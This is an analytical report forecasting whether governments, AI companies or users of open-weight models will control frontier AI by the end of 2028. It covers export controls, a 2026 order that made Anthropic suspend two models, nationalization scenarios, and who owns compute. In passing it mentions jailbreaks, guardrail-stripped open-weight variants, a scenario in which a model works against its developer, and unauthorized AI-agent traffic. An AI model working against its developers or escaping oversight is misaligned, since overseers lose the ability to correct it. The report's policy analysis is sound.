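# Who will hold practical power over AI by the end of 2028: governments, companies or the users of open models

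## What practical power over AI means

Practical power over an AI system is the actual ability, not just the formal authority, to decide whether anyone builds, releases, uses, changes or stops it. At the end of 2026, government officials, company executives and the engineers who run downloaded models each have some of this power. Forecasters disagree about how much each group will have at the end of 2028. They disagree mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

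Some people expect governments, above all the United States, to take control of advanced AI and decide what companies may build and release. Others expect the companies to keep control, because they employ the people who understand the models and pay for the machines that run them. A third group expects capable models that anyone can download to put AI beyond the control of both companies and governments. Still others expect several bodies to share control, with none of them in charge.

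Predicting who will control AI is different from recommending who should. Someone can expect the US government to take control and dread it, or want open models to spread and doubt that they will. Writers on the subject often make forecasts and recommendations together. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes technology companies whose reach is starting to resemble that of countries, and then advises US policymakers to build strong relations with them. That description could be right even if the advice is wrong.

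### How a model is made and reaches its users

A frontier model starts with compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. By Segal's figures the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in linked AI processors in May 2025, and China 15 per cent. Most of the money is private. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. (The years differ and "investment" covers more than research, so the ratio is only rough.)

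The developer trains the model on those chips. Software repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power on each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, which engineers call post-training. This matters for control because anyone with the weights and some compute can attempt post-training too.

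At release, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of its partners. Customers send requests to the server and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, often on Hugging Face, a repository that hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank. The report uses "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. People who download such a model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

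Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a developer can choose a release between fully open and fully closed, such as starting with a small group of users and widening access in stages, or admitting outsiders only for set purposes. They also note that a downloaded model is of little use without cloud computing and technical training. Even when anyone may download a model, only those who can buy or rent enough machines can run it.

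### Five decisions

Practical power consists of five decisions, and a person can hold one of them without the rest.

| Decision | Who can make it for a closed model | Who can make it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| To build | The developer, if it can get chips, power and money; governments that control chip sales | The same |
| To release | The developer; a government able to delay or forbid the launch | The developer, once; a government only if it acts before publication |
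| To set terms of use | The developer, which can watch traffic and close accounts; big customers, by bargaining | The developer, in a licence; in practice, whoever runs the copy |
| To change or copy | The developer; outsiders can only imitate the model | Anyone with the file, the skill and enough compute |
| To stop | The developer; a government able to command the developer | Each holder, for that holder's copy; nobody, for all copies |

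The first row is the same for both because a developer needs as many chips whether or not it plans to publish its weights. A government's main tool here is export control, a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical data abroad or giving foreigners access to them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. In November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. Such measures make compute scarcer or more expensive for a developer, but they seldom determine on their own whether a model gets built.

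A government can block the release of a closed model by stopping the provider from offering access, but for an open-weight model it has to stop the developer from publishing the weights, a distinction made in *Responsibility follows control*, a commentator's blog post on dri.es. It can therefore still act against a closed model after launch, but must act against an open-weight model before the weights are published. US government staff currently test models before public release, but this review excludes open-weight models, as Tech Policy Press notes. In China, authorities were apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, Uren (2026) wrote in July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

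Terms of use bind people only if somebody can see who breaks them. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The publisher of an open-weight model has only a licence, and has to find a user who breaks it before taking legal action. Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese military users allegedly used Meta's model even though its licence prohibited military use.

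Open and closed models differ most in how easily outsiders can change or copy them. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Users can remove safety guardrails just as easily. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes thousands of variants on Hugging Face from which somebody has deliberately removed every guardrail. Outsiders who want to copy a closed model without stealing its weights have to use distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs to reproduce part of its ability.

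The original developer of an open-weight model can influence later versions only through choices it makes before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Nobody can revise that filtering once the weights are public, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about design and training decisions generally.

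A recent case shows how a government can stop the use of a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. The department later reversed its decision, according to Lawfare. A similar order could not have shut down an open-weight model everywhere. A government can press repositories to delete the file and cloud companies to refuse to host it, but copies on private machines would keep running.

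### Formal authority and practical power

Formal authority is a legal right to make one of these decisions, whether or not its holder can enforce it. Two invented cases show how much it can differ from practical power.

In the first case, a statute lets a national regulator ban any model it finds dangerous. The regulator bans an open-weight model eight weeks after publication, and the developer and then the large repositories take the file down. By then 40,000 people, many of them abroad, have downloaded it, and some have altered and renamed their copies. The regulator can still deter the country's banks and hospitals from using the model openly, but it cannot find the copies and no longer decides whether the model runs.

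An official can have practical power over a launch without legal authority over it. Suppose a company is ready to launch a closed model, and an official asks it to wait sixty days. The company's lawyers confirm that it may refuse, but the official's department is about to rule on permits for the company's next data centre, so the company waits. The official has this power only while the company needs the permits. A rival that had already built its data centres might have refused.

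US policy in 2026 has looked much like the second case. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to show frontier models to the government before wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order requires no licence or preclearance. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have required either without statutory authority. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, argues that the June action against Anthropic turned the framework into de facto licensing.

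These readings are compatible because the lawyers are describing formal authority and the think tank is describing practical power. Whether the think tank is right depends on what would happen to a developer that skipped the review, and outsiders have little evidence about that. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that nobody could tell which models it covers.

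### What shows that a veto is real

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint by four researchers in Sweden and Britain, gives the fullest account of how different bodies hold different vetoes over AI. The researchers distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that these "sit in different hands" with no structure to connect them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, but cannot stop them. Investors could factor risk into their valuations but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. Each body has a power that the others lack. For example, a legislature can attach conditions to a defence budget, and a hospital can decline to buy a system.

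A veto is a weaker power than command. Being able to block a launch doesn't let an official get a better model built or decide what the blocked one would have done. Similarly, the Roman tribunes, one of the paper's historical examples, could forbid an act of government but could not govern.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for four things to distinguish a working veto from a nominal one: a named person who makes the decision, a date from which the arrangement holds, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the holder has used, or has tested under independent observation. If the stop has been neither used nor tested, they want that admitted. They wrote the test to make companies accountable, but it is nearly as useful to a forecaster. Three of the four researchers disclose that they build tools for this kind of decision review.

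The June shutdown passes most of this test. The department sent its letter at 5:21 p.m. on a known date, the letter covered two named models, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying. Because Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed, the episode doesn't show how the veto would fare against a company that refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, and no court had settled the matter when Anthropic complied. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident. But a bill confers no authority, and even if it became law, it would be unclear whether the department would use the power.

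Those who hold strong powers sometimes fail to use them, so a statute alone may not show who is in charge. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Overseers can also lose practical power over AI if they understand too late what it is doing. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but recognized what it meant only after an audit in July. According to one paper, when a system changes faster than its overseers can understand it, "formal authority may remain while practical control disappears".

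However, the test misses threats that work without being carried out, because a company that believes a threat gives way before anyone has to stop it. The paper partly acknowledges this when it says the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. Relevant evidence therefore includes launches that companies delayed and contracts they rewrote after an official objected, along with any account of why. This evidence is harder to get than a timestamped letter, and companies have reasons to slant it.

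### Why the end of 2028

Two years is a short time for legislation, but it is long enough for closed AI models to pull ahead and open-weight models to catch up many times. Özcan and colleagues report that in roughly the first half of 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead with new closed models, and DeepSeek nearly caught up by updating its open-weight model. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is called the catch-up lag.

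The period almost exactly matches the term of one US Congress, which follows the November 2026 elections and sits from January 2027 to January 2029. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, a Republican, stays in office until 20 January 2029. A federal law that shifts control before the end of 2028 therefore needs either his agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

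Americans elect their next president on 7 November 2028. The campaign may well change what officials attempt and what companies concede, since both will be guessing who will win. But the winner takes office three weeks after the end of 2028, so what the next president does to the AI companies falls outside the period this report covers.

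## The forecast that governments will take control

The best-known forecast of government control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. One chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human.

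In his scenario, startling new models arrive in 2025 and 2026, and AI earns the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Around 2026 or 2027 something frightens the US government. Perhaps a model helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks a critical system, or investigators find Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The companies then agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and allied democracies join in. Between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and superintelligence follows by 2030.

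Aschenbrenner thinks the government could take control of AI without nationalizing the companies, that is, without taking ownership or full operational command of them. He expects "a more suave orchestration", similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers.

He models the timing on the spring of 2020, when US officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then shut the country down and spent trillions. If he is right, a government that looks idle now may still act suddenly. That is a fair point, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove before its deadline. He says his main claim is descriptive, but the chapter also argues at length that a government project is the only sane option. He is not confident the government would run it well.

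Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a more detailed story in *AI 2027*, and call much of it guesswork. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly hires it for cyber work, data analysis and research. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that hacks nearly as well as the best humans. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers from the technology industry argue against it, and he only adds security requirements to the contract. Chinese agents then steal the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

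In the AI 2027 scenario, officials have a contingency plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They would take data centres from rival companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Officials join OpenBrain's management only in October, after a whistleblower reveals that its newest model seems to be working against the company. An expanded contract creates an Oversight Committee of executives and government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when staff protest. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In the other, summarized on the scenario's website, the United States combines its leading AI projects and centralizes compute.

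In the AI 2027 scenario, officials gain control without a new law, mostly by adding terms to a procurement contract. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to stop the company. According to another page on the AI 2027 site, about role-playing exercises that start from the scenario, major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer. The date of any government takeover therefore depends on how fast AI advances.

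### What had come true by December 2026

In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions had come true or were on course, but most of those about control had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a joint project, and it had loosened export controls. The voluntary review framework and the order to Anthropic came in June, after Dubach's cutoff, but neither amounts to a joint project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

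*AI 2027* forecast that a fictional AI company would contract with the Defense Department, and a real company, Anthropic, did so earlier than predicted. Anthropic had put its Claude model into classified government systems by the beginning of 2026, according to The Cairo Review's summer 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The article also cites reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic was less compliant than the fictional company, and its dispute with the Pentagon over military use became public.

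In the same scenario, China starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its best researchers around one company. That has not happened, judging by the Cairo Review's description of intense competition among private Chinese developers.

US officials have intervened more in model releases than *AI 2027* predicted. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain releases a powerful public model in July 2027, and no official approval is mentioned. By June 2026, US officials had arranged to see models before release and had forced a company to withdraw two models. Both forecasts expect officials to control development, but so far they have gained more power over releases.

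### The argument and its weak points

Both forecasts rest on three premises: advanced AI will become decisive for national security, states do not leave decisive capabilities in private hands, and AI companies depend on the state for chips, electricity, protection and contracts. The conclusion is that the state will command these companies.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise by arguing that superintelligence could make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. There is already good evidence for the weaker claim that AI is useful for national security. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of what it could do in the wrong hands, and the National Security Agency wanted to use it. But the forecast can come true on time only if officials come to see AI as decisive, not merely useful, before the end of 2028.

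*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027 two months after the essay appeared. Models have improved so much since then that Kannegieter's doubts now apply better to superintelligence than to hacking. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons because people use his chips for video games, logistics and medical imaging. A government that wants those benefits cannot easily keep the technology out of public use.

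A more serious objection is that officials might not notice in time. Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a workshop for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, where they asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Participants said that such a system might not attract much attention, and that progress could be too fast for the government to launch its own project.

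The second premise is that states keep decisive capabilities for themselves. Aschenbrenner compares leaving AI to private companies with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He notes that US companies are allowed to make parts for nuclear weapons but never to possess an assembled one. The historical record is mixed. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave participants data on 35 American innovations, sorted into five classes. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 23 per cent of past AI developments. A forecaster who treats AI as a megaproject therefore starts from a rate of government leadership more than three times that of a forecaster who relies on past AI developments.

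The best objection to this premise is that a state can get what it wants without taking over AI companies. US officials who already get early access to the best models have less reason to run the companies that make them. China's government can compel its companies more easily than Washington can. Yet the Cairo Review expects it to steer them through procurement, standards and access to compute, because a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers it needs. The article says this could change, for example if there were a crisis over Taiwan or if an indispensable company resisted guidance. Even then, it expects the government to tighten licensing before seizing a company.

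The case for the third premise, dependence, is strongest on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organization RAND that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Chips are another point of pressure because their supply chain is concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in it have only one to three companies. By comparison, he counts at least six manufacturers for each item on the main international control list for nuclear goods.

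But the government depends on the companies too. Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency, according to the Cairo Review. Participants in the workshop thought the government might leave development to private companies because it lacks its own experts. Even in *AI 2027*, where the government gains a great deal of control, protests by employees save the chief executive's job.

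Even if all three premises are true, they don't support so strong a conclusion. They give officials a motive and some leverage, which may be enough for a veto. To command a company, officials must also be willing to run it, have a workable legal basis and keep the researchers from leaving. Aschenbrenner says the government will be at the helm "one way or another", which covers arrangements with very different consequences. He notes that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but freely develops and sells civilian airliners. An AI company on the same terms might still decide what nearly all of its customers get.

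### From voluntary tests to nationalization

Most forecasts of government control describe soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through contracts, security rules, release approvals and conditions on chips or power, without taking ownership. The table starts with the weakest form of control, and its percentages come from the workshop.

| Form | What officials can decide | Who expects or describes it |
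|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing formally; they see a model early and can ask for changes | The Cairo Review, as a stage the US has largely reached |
| Release approval | Whether a finished model may reach the public | The Cairo Review, as the next stage; Belfield, as a later phase of regulation |
| Exclusive contract | What one chosen company builds for the state, and under what security rules | Kokotajlo and colleagues, for 2026 and 2027; Anderson-Samways and Delaney: 9% |
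| Joint public-private project | Whether to start or stop training, and who gets the model | Aschenbrenner, by 2027 or 2028; Anderson-Samways and Delaney: 14% |
| Nationalization | Everything the company could decide | The Cairo Review, only after a crisis or once milder stages fail; Anderson-Samways and Delaney: 4% |

Governments need not go through these forms in sequence. The order to Anthropic had much the same effect as refusing to approve a release, although no approval system existed. The Cairo Review article argues that soft nationalization may advance more through crises like this one than through legislation. It lists four developments that could push Washington towards the stronger forms: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.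 It still describes formal nationalization as a distant prospect, partly because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

The workshop's percentages are parts of a larger estimate. Participants gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The rest of that 34 per cent comes from a government laboratory (4 per cent) and legal compulsion of a company (3 per cent). The policy experts averaged 40 per cent for the total and the professional forecasters 28 per cent. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform, put the chance at only 13 per cent on a similar question.

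Participants gave the 34 per cent figure on the assumption that somebody in the United States would build such a system first, and by 2035. It is therefore not the chance of government control by the end of 2028, since the government would have much longer to act. On the other hand, Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the model. A company's project would not qualify even if the president received daily reports on the training run and could halt it. The figure therefore leaves out much of what this report calls practical power. It also comes from only eleven people. Their average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and they barely changed their estimates after discussing them.

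### How a central or allied project would work

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how the US government could run a single AGI project, without predicting or recommending one. She suggests the president might use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of essential goods and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The project could then use so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the companies remained privately owned. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

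Her proposed safeguards show how much a government would have to set up before it could run such a project competently. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals and whenever training compute grew by a set amount. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or refuse the training of new models, and separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Without similar safeguards, officials could own a model and still depend on its engineers to tell them what it can do.

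Belfield describes a path from regulation to a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and might later need its approval to begin them. Regulators would also set security rules, inspect data centres and, finally, decide whether models could be released. Governments would enforce these rules by controlling access to chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not get enough to train a frontier model. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, attract more investment if the pilot succeeded, and then take in the remaining frontier projects.

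He wrote in September 2024 that building such institutions might take years or decades. At that pace, the pilot might exist by the end of 2028, but the partnership would be unlikely to have absorbed the leading companies. His plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of compute. If developers found a way to train frontier models with much less compute, governments would lose much of their leverage.

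### The Manhattan Project and the telephone takeover

Aschenbrenner compares his forecast with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison supports his claim that a slow government can suddenly commit itself. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi received only about $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not start until December 1941. If the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026 were the equivalent of that letter, the same delay would put the start of a full-scale effort in the second half of 2028. This is only an illustration, because the United States was on the brink of a world war in December 1941, which made the work much more urgent.

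However, the Manhattan Project was a government project from the start. The government hired private contractors but never had to take a working business from its owners. The need for money was also a stronger reason for public control in the 1940s. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the project cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output at its peak, equivalent to about $100 billion today. That is roughly the yearly investment that had been committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI. Private investors can therefore already pay for AI on that scale, although the trillions in Aschenbrenner's forecast might be beyond them.

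The federal takeover of US telephone and telegraph lines in 1918 is closer to the AI case, because private companies owned the lines. Congress authorized the takeover in July, while the country was at war, and President Wilson put the Post Office in charge from 1 August. The owners kept their property and received compensation. Company managers still ran the lines, but under the Postmaster General, who raised the rates. The government gave the lines back a year later.

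This shows that the US government can take operational command of an established private industry within weeks, without buying it. But it used a wartime statute, and no comparable law covers AI companies in peacetime. The Post Office also had an easier job, since it only had to keep an existing network working. Officials who took over an AI company would need it to keep inventing, and its researchers could resign. The government also returned the lines quickly. A government could likewise seize an AI company in 2027 and no longer control it at the end of 2028.

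### What people said about nationalization in 2026

Few public statements about nationalization in 2026 were real forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to making one during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". In the same remarks he said that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that was a preference rather than a forecast.

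Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned a technology conference that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Palantir profits when the industry works with the Pentagon. Elon Musk called Karp's warning a good point. The podcaster Kevin Roose feared that the Anthropic dispute might be an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

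Others want the state to do more. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) would accept nationalization if necessary, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls for an effort modelled on the federal programme that sped up Covid vaccines. These appeals show that the idea has supporters in Washington, but not that officials intend to act on it. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. Some senior officials have discussed the government taking shares in AI companies, but a shareholder does not necessarily control what a company releases.

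Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization, a broader use of the term than the one here. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that competition and innovation would suffer. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead. He warns about the effects of government control but does not estimate how likely it is. His warning could still affect the outcome, since a president who believed it would have a reason to leave the companies alone, as the president in *AI 2027* does.

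AI executives may make government control more likely by how they describe their products. Several have compared the dangers of advanced AI to those of nuclear weapons, partly to argue for stronger safeguards. The Cairo Review points out that this comparison also gives officials a reason to treat the companies as part of national defence.

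## The forecast that companies will keep control

Other forecasters expect company executives to make most of the real decisions about frontier AI at the end of 2028. In their view, officials will sometimes delay a launch or block a sale, but the companies will choose what to train, when to release it and whom to serve. The companies would keep control without defying anybody, because governments would lack the computers, the knowledge or the political will to take it from them.

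Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, comes close to this view when he writes in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over a digital realm that regulators cannot reach. Segal, who quotes him, thinks the companies could set technical and safety standards that constrain governments, and could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes. Neither gives a date or a probability. The closest estimate is from the workshop held by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, which produced a figure of 34 per cent for government-led projects. That leaves 66 per cent for projects that the government would not lead, though officials might still supervise some of them closely.

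### Who owns the machines

Private companies own all five of the largest AI data centres known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and buildings used for AI. The table gives its estimates from late November 2026, with computing capacity measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
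| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by a factor of more than 1.4, and in early November its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. The concentration of ownership is clearer. By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

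The companies are still building, and the four biggest spenders told investors in October that they expect capital spending totalling $720–740 billion for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Meta's July results had given a slightly wider range (Meta, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows itself down.

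Public spending is tiny by comparison. The Pentagon asked Congress for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in the 2027 fiscal year, its first request of the kind, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Between July and September, the four companies spent more than that every two days on average. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter. Official counts of federal AI research also leave out defence work, according to NITRD, the federal office that compiles them. But no plausible correction would close the gap. A government that wanted to train its own frontier model by 2028 would almost certainly have to use machines that companies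 own.

However, a data centre cannot move and is hard to hide. Epoch's researchers have found 99 of them from public evidence such as permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and a government has better sources. At full capacity these sites would draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Each needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the companies will need much more of all three before the end of 2028. Microsoft's largest planned site, in Wisconsin, should be complete in the second quarter of that year, and the New Carlisle expansion is due the same year.

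Permits give public authorities real leverage, but mostly over whether data centres get built. A county board or a state utility regulator can stop a new data centre but has no say in which models run in an existing one. Permits would give authorities power over model releases only if somebody coordinated them and made them depend on how a company behaves. The federal government is better placed to do this than a county, and it can also restrict chips.

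The companies also depend on investors. Over the year to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) was 70 per cent lower than a year before. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief said in the same week that demand still exceeded supply, so a crash does not look imminent. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects that governments might feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons if it did crash. A company that needed a rescue would find it hard to refuse the government's conditions.

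The forecast also wrongly treats "the companies" as one group. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as the property of SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. A hardware owner could put pressure on a developer for commercial reasons, and an official who wanted to restrain Anthropic could start with Amazon. So companies might well keep control through 2028 while the power to decide moves from model developers to data centre owners.

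### What the companies know first

A frontier model exists for some time before the public can use it. Once training produces a working version, the developer's staff can run it on the company's own servers. They use it to write code, plan and run experiments, and test or help train its successor. Meanwhile, other staff look for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before executives decide whether to release the model. A rule that applies at release doesn't cover any of this earlier work.

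OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, for at least 27 days before any customer did. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The first selected customers got access on 3 September. Until then, OpenAI had a model it considered possibly dangerous, and outsiders could examine it only with the company's permission.

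Much of a developer's compute goes into this private work. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a finished model. A law that made companies report their largest training runs, as in the first stage of Belfield's plan, would therefore miss much of what they do.

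The companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's systems in May 2026. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

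Both companies report these figures about themselves, and both profit if investors and customers believe them. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The code figure measures volume, which is weak evidence of whether the code mattered. OpenAI also reported a less flattering result, noted by Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Still, even heavily discounted, the figures support the case for company control. If models do a growing share of the research inside a company, outsiders will learn less from published papers and from watching whom the company hires.

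Public evaluators have little money to close the gap. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the next year. Britain started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and the institute has hired a larger technical staff than its US counterpart. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. Both public budgets would be small by comparison even if they had since grown tenfold.

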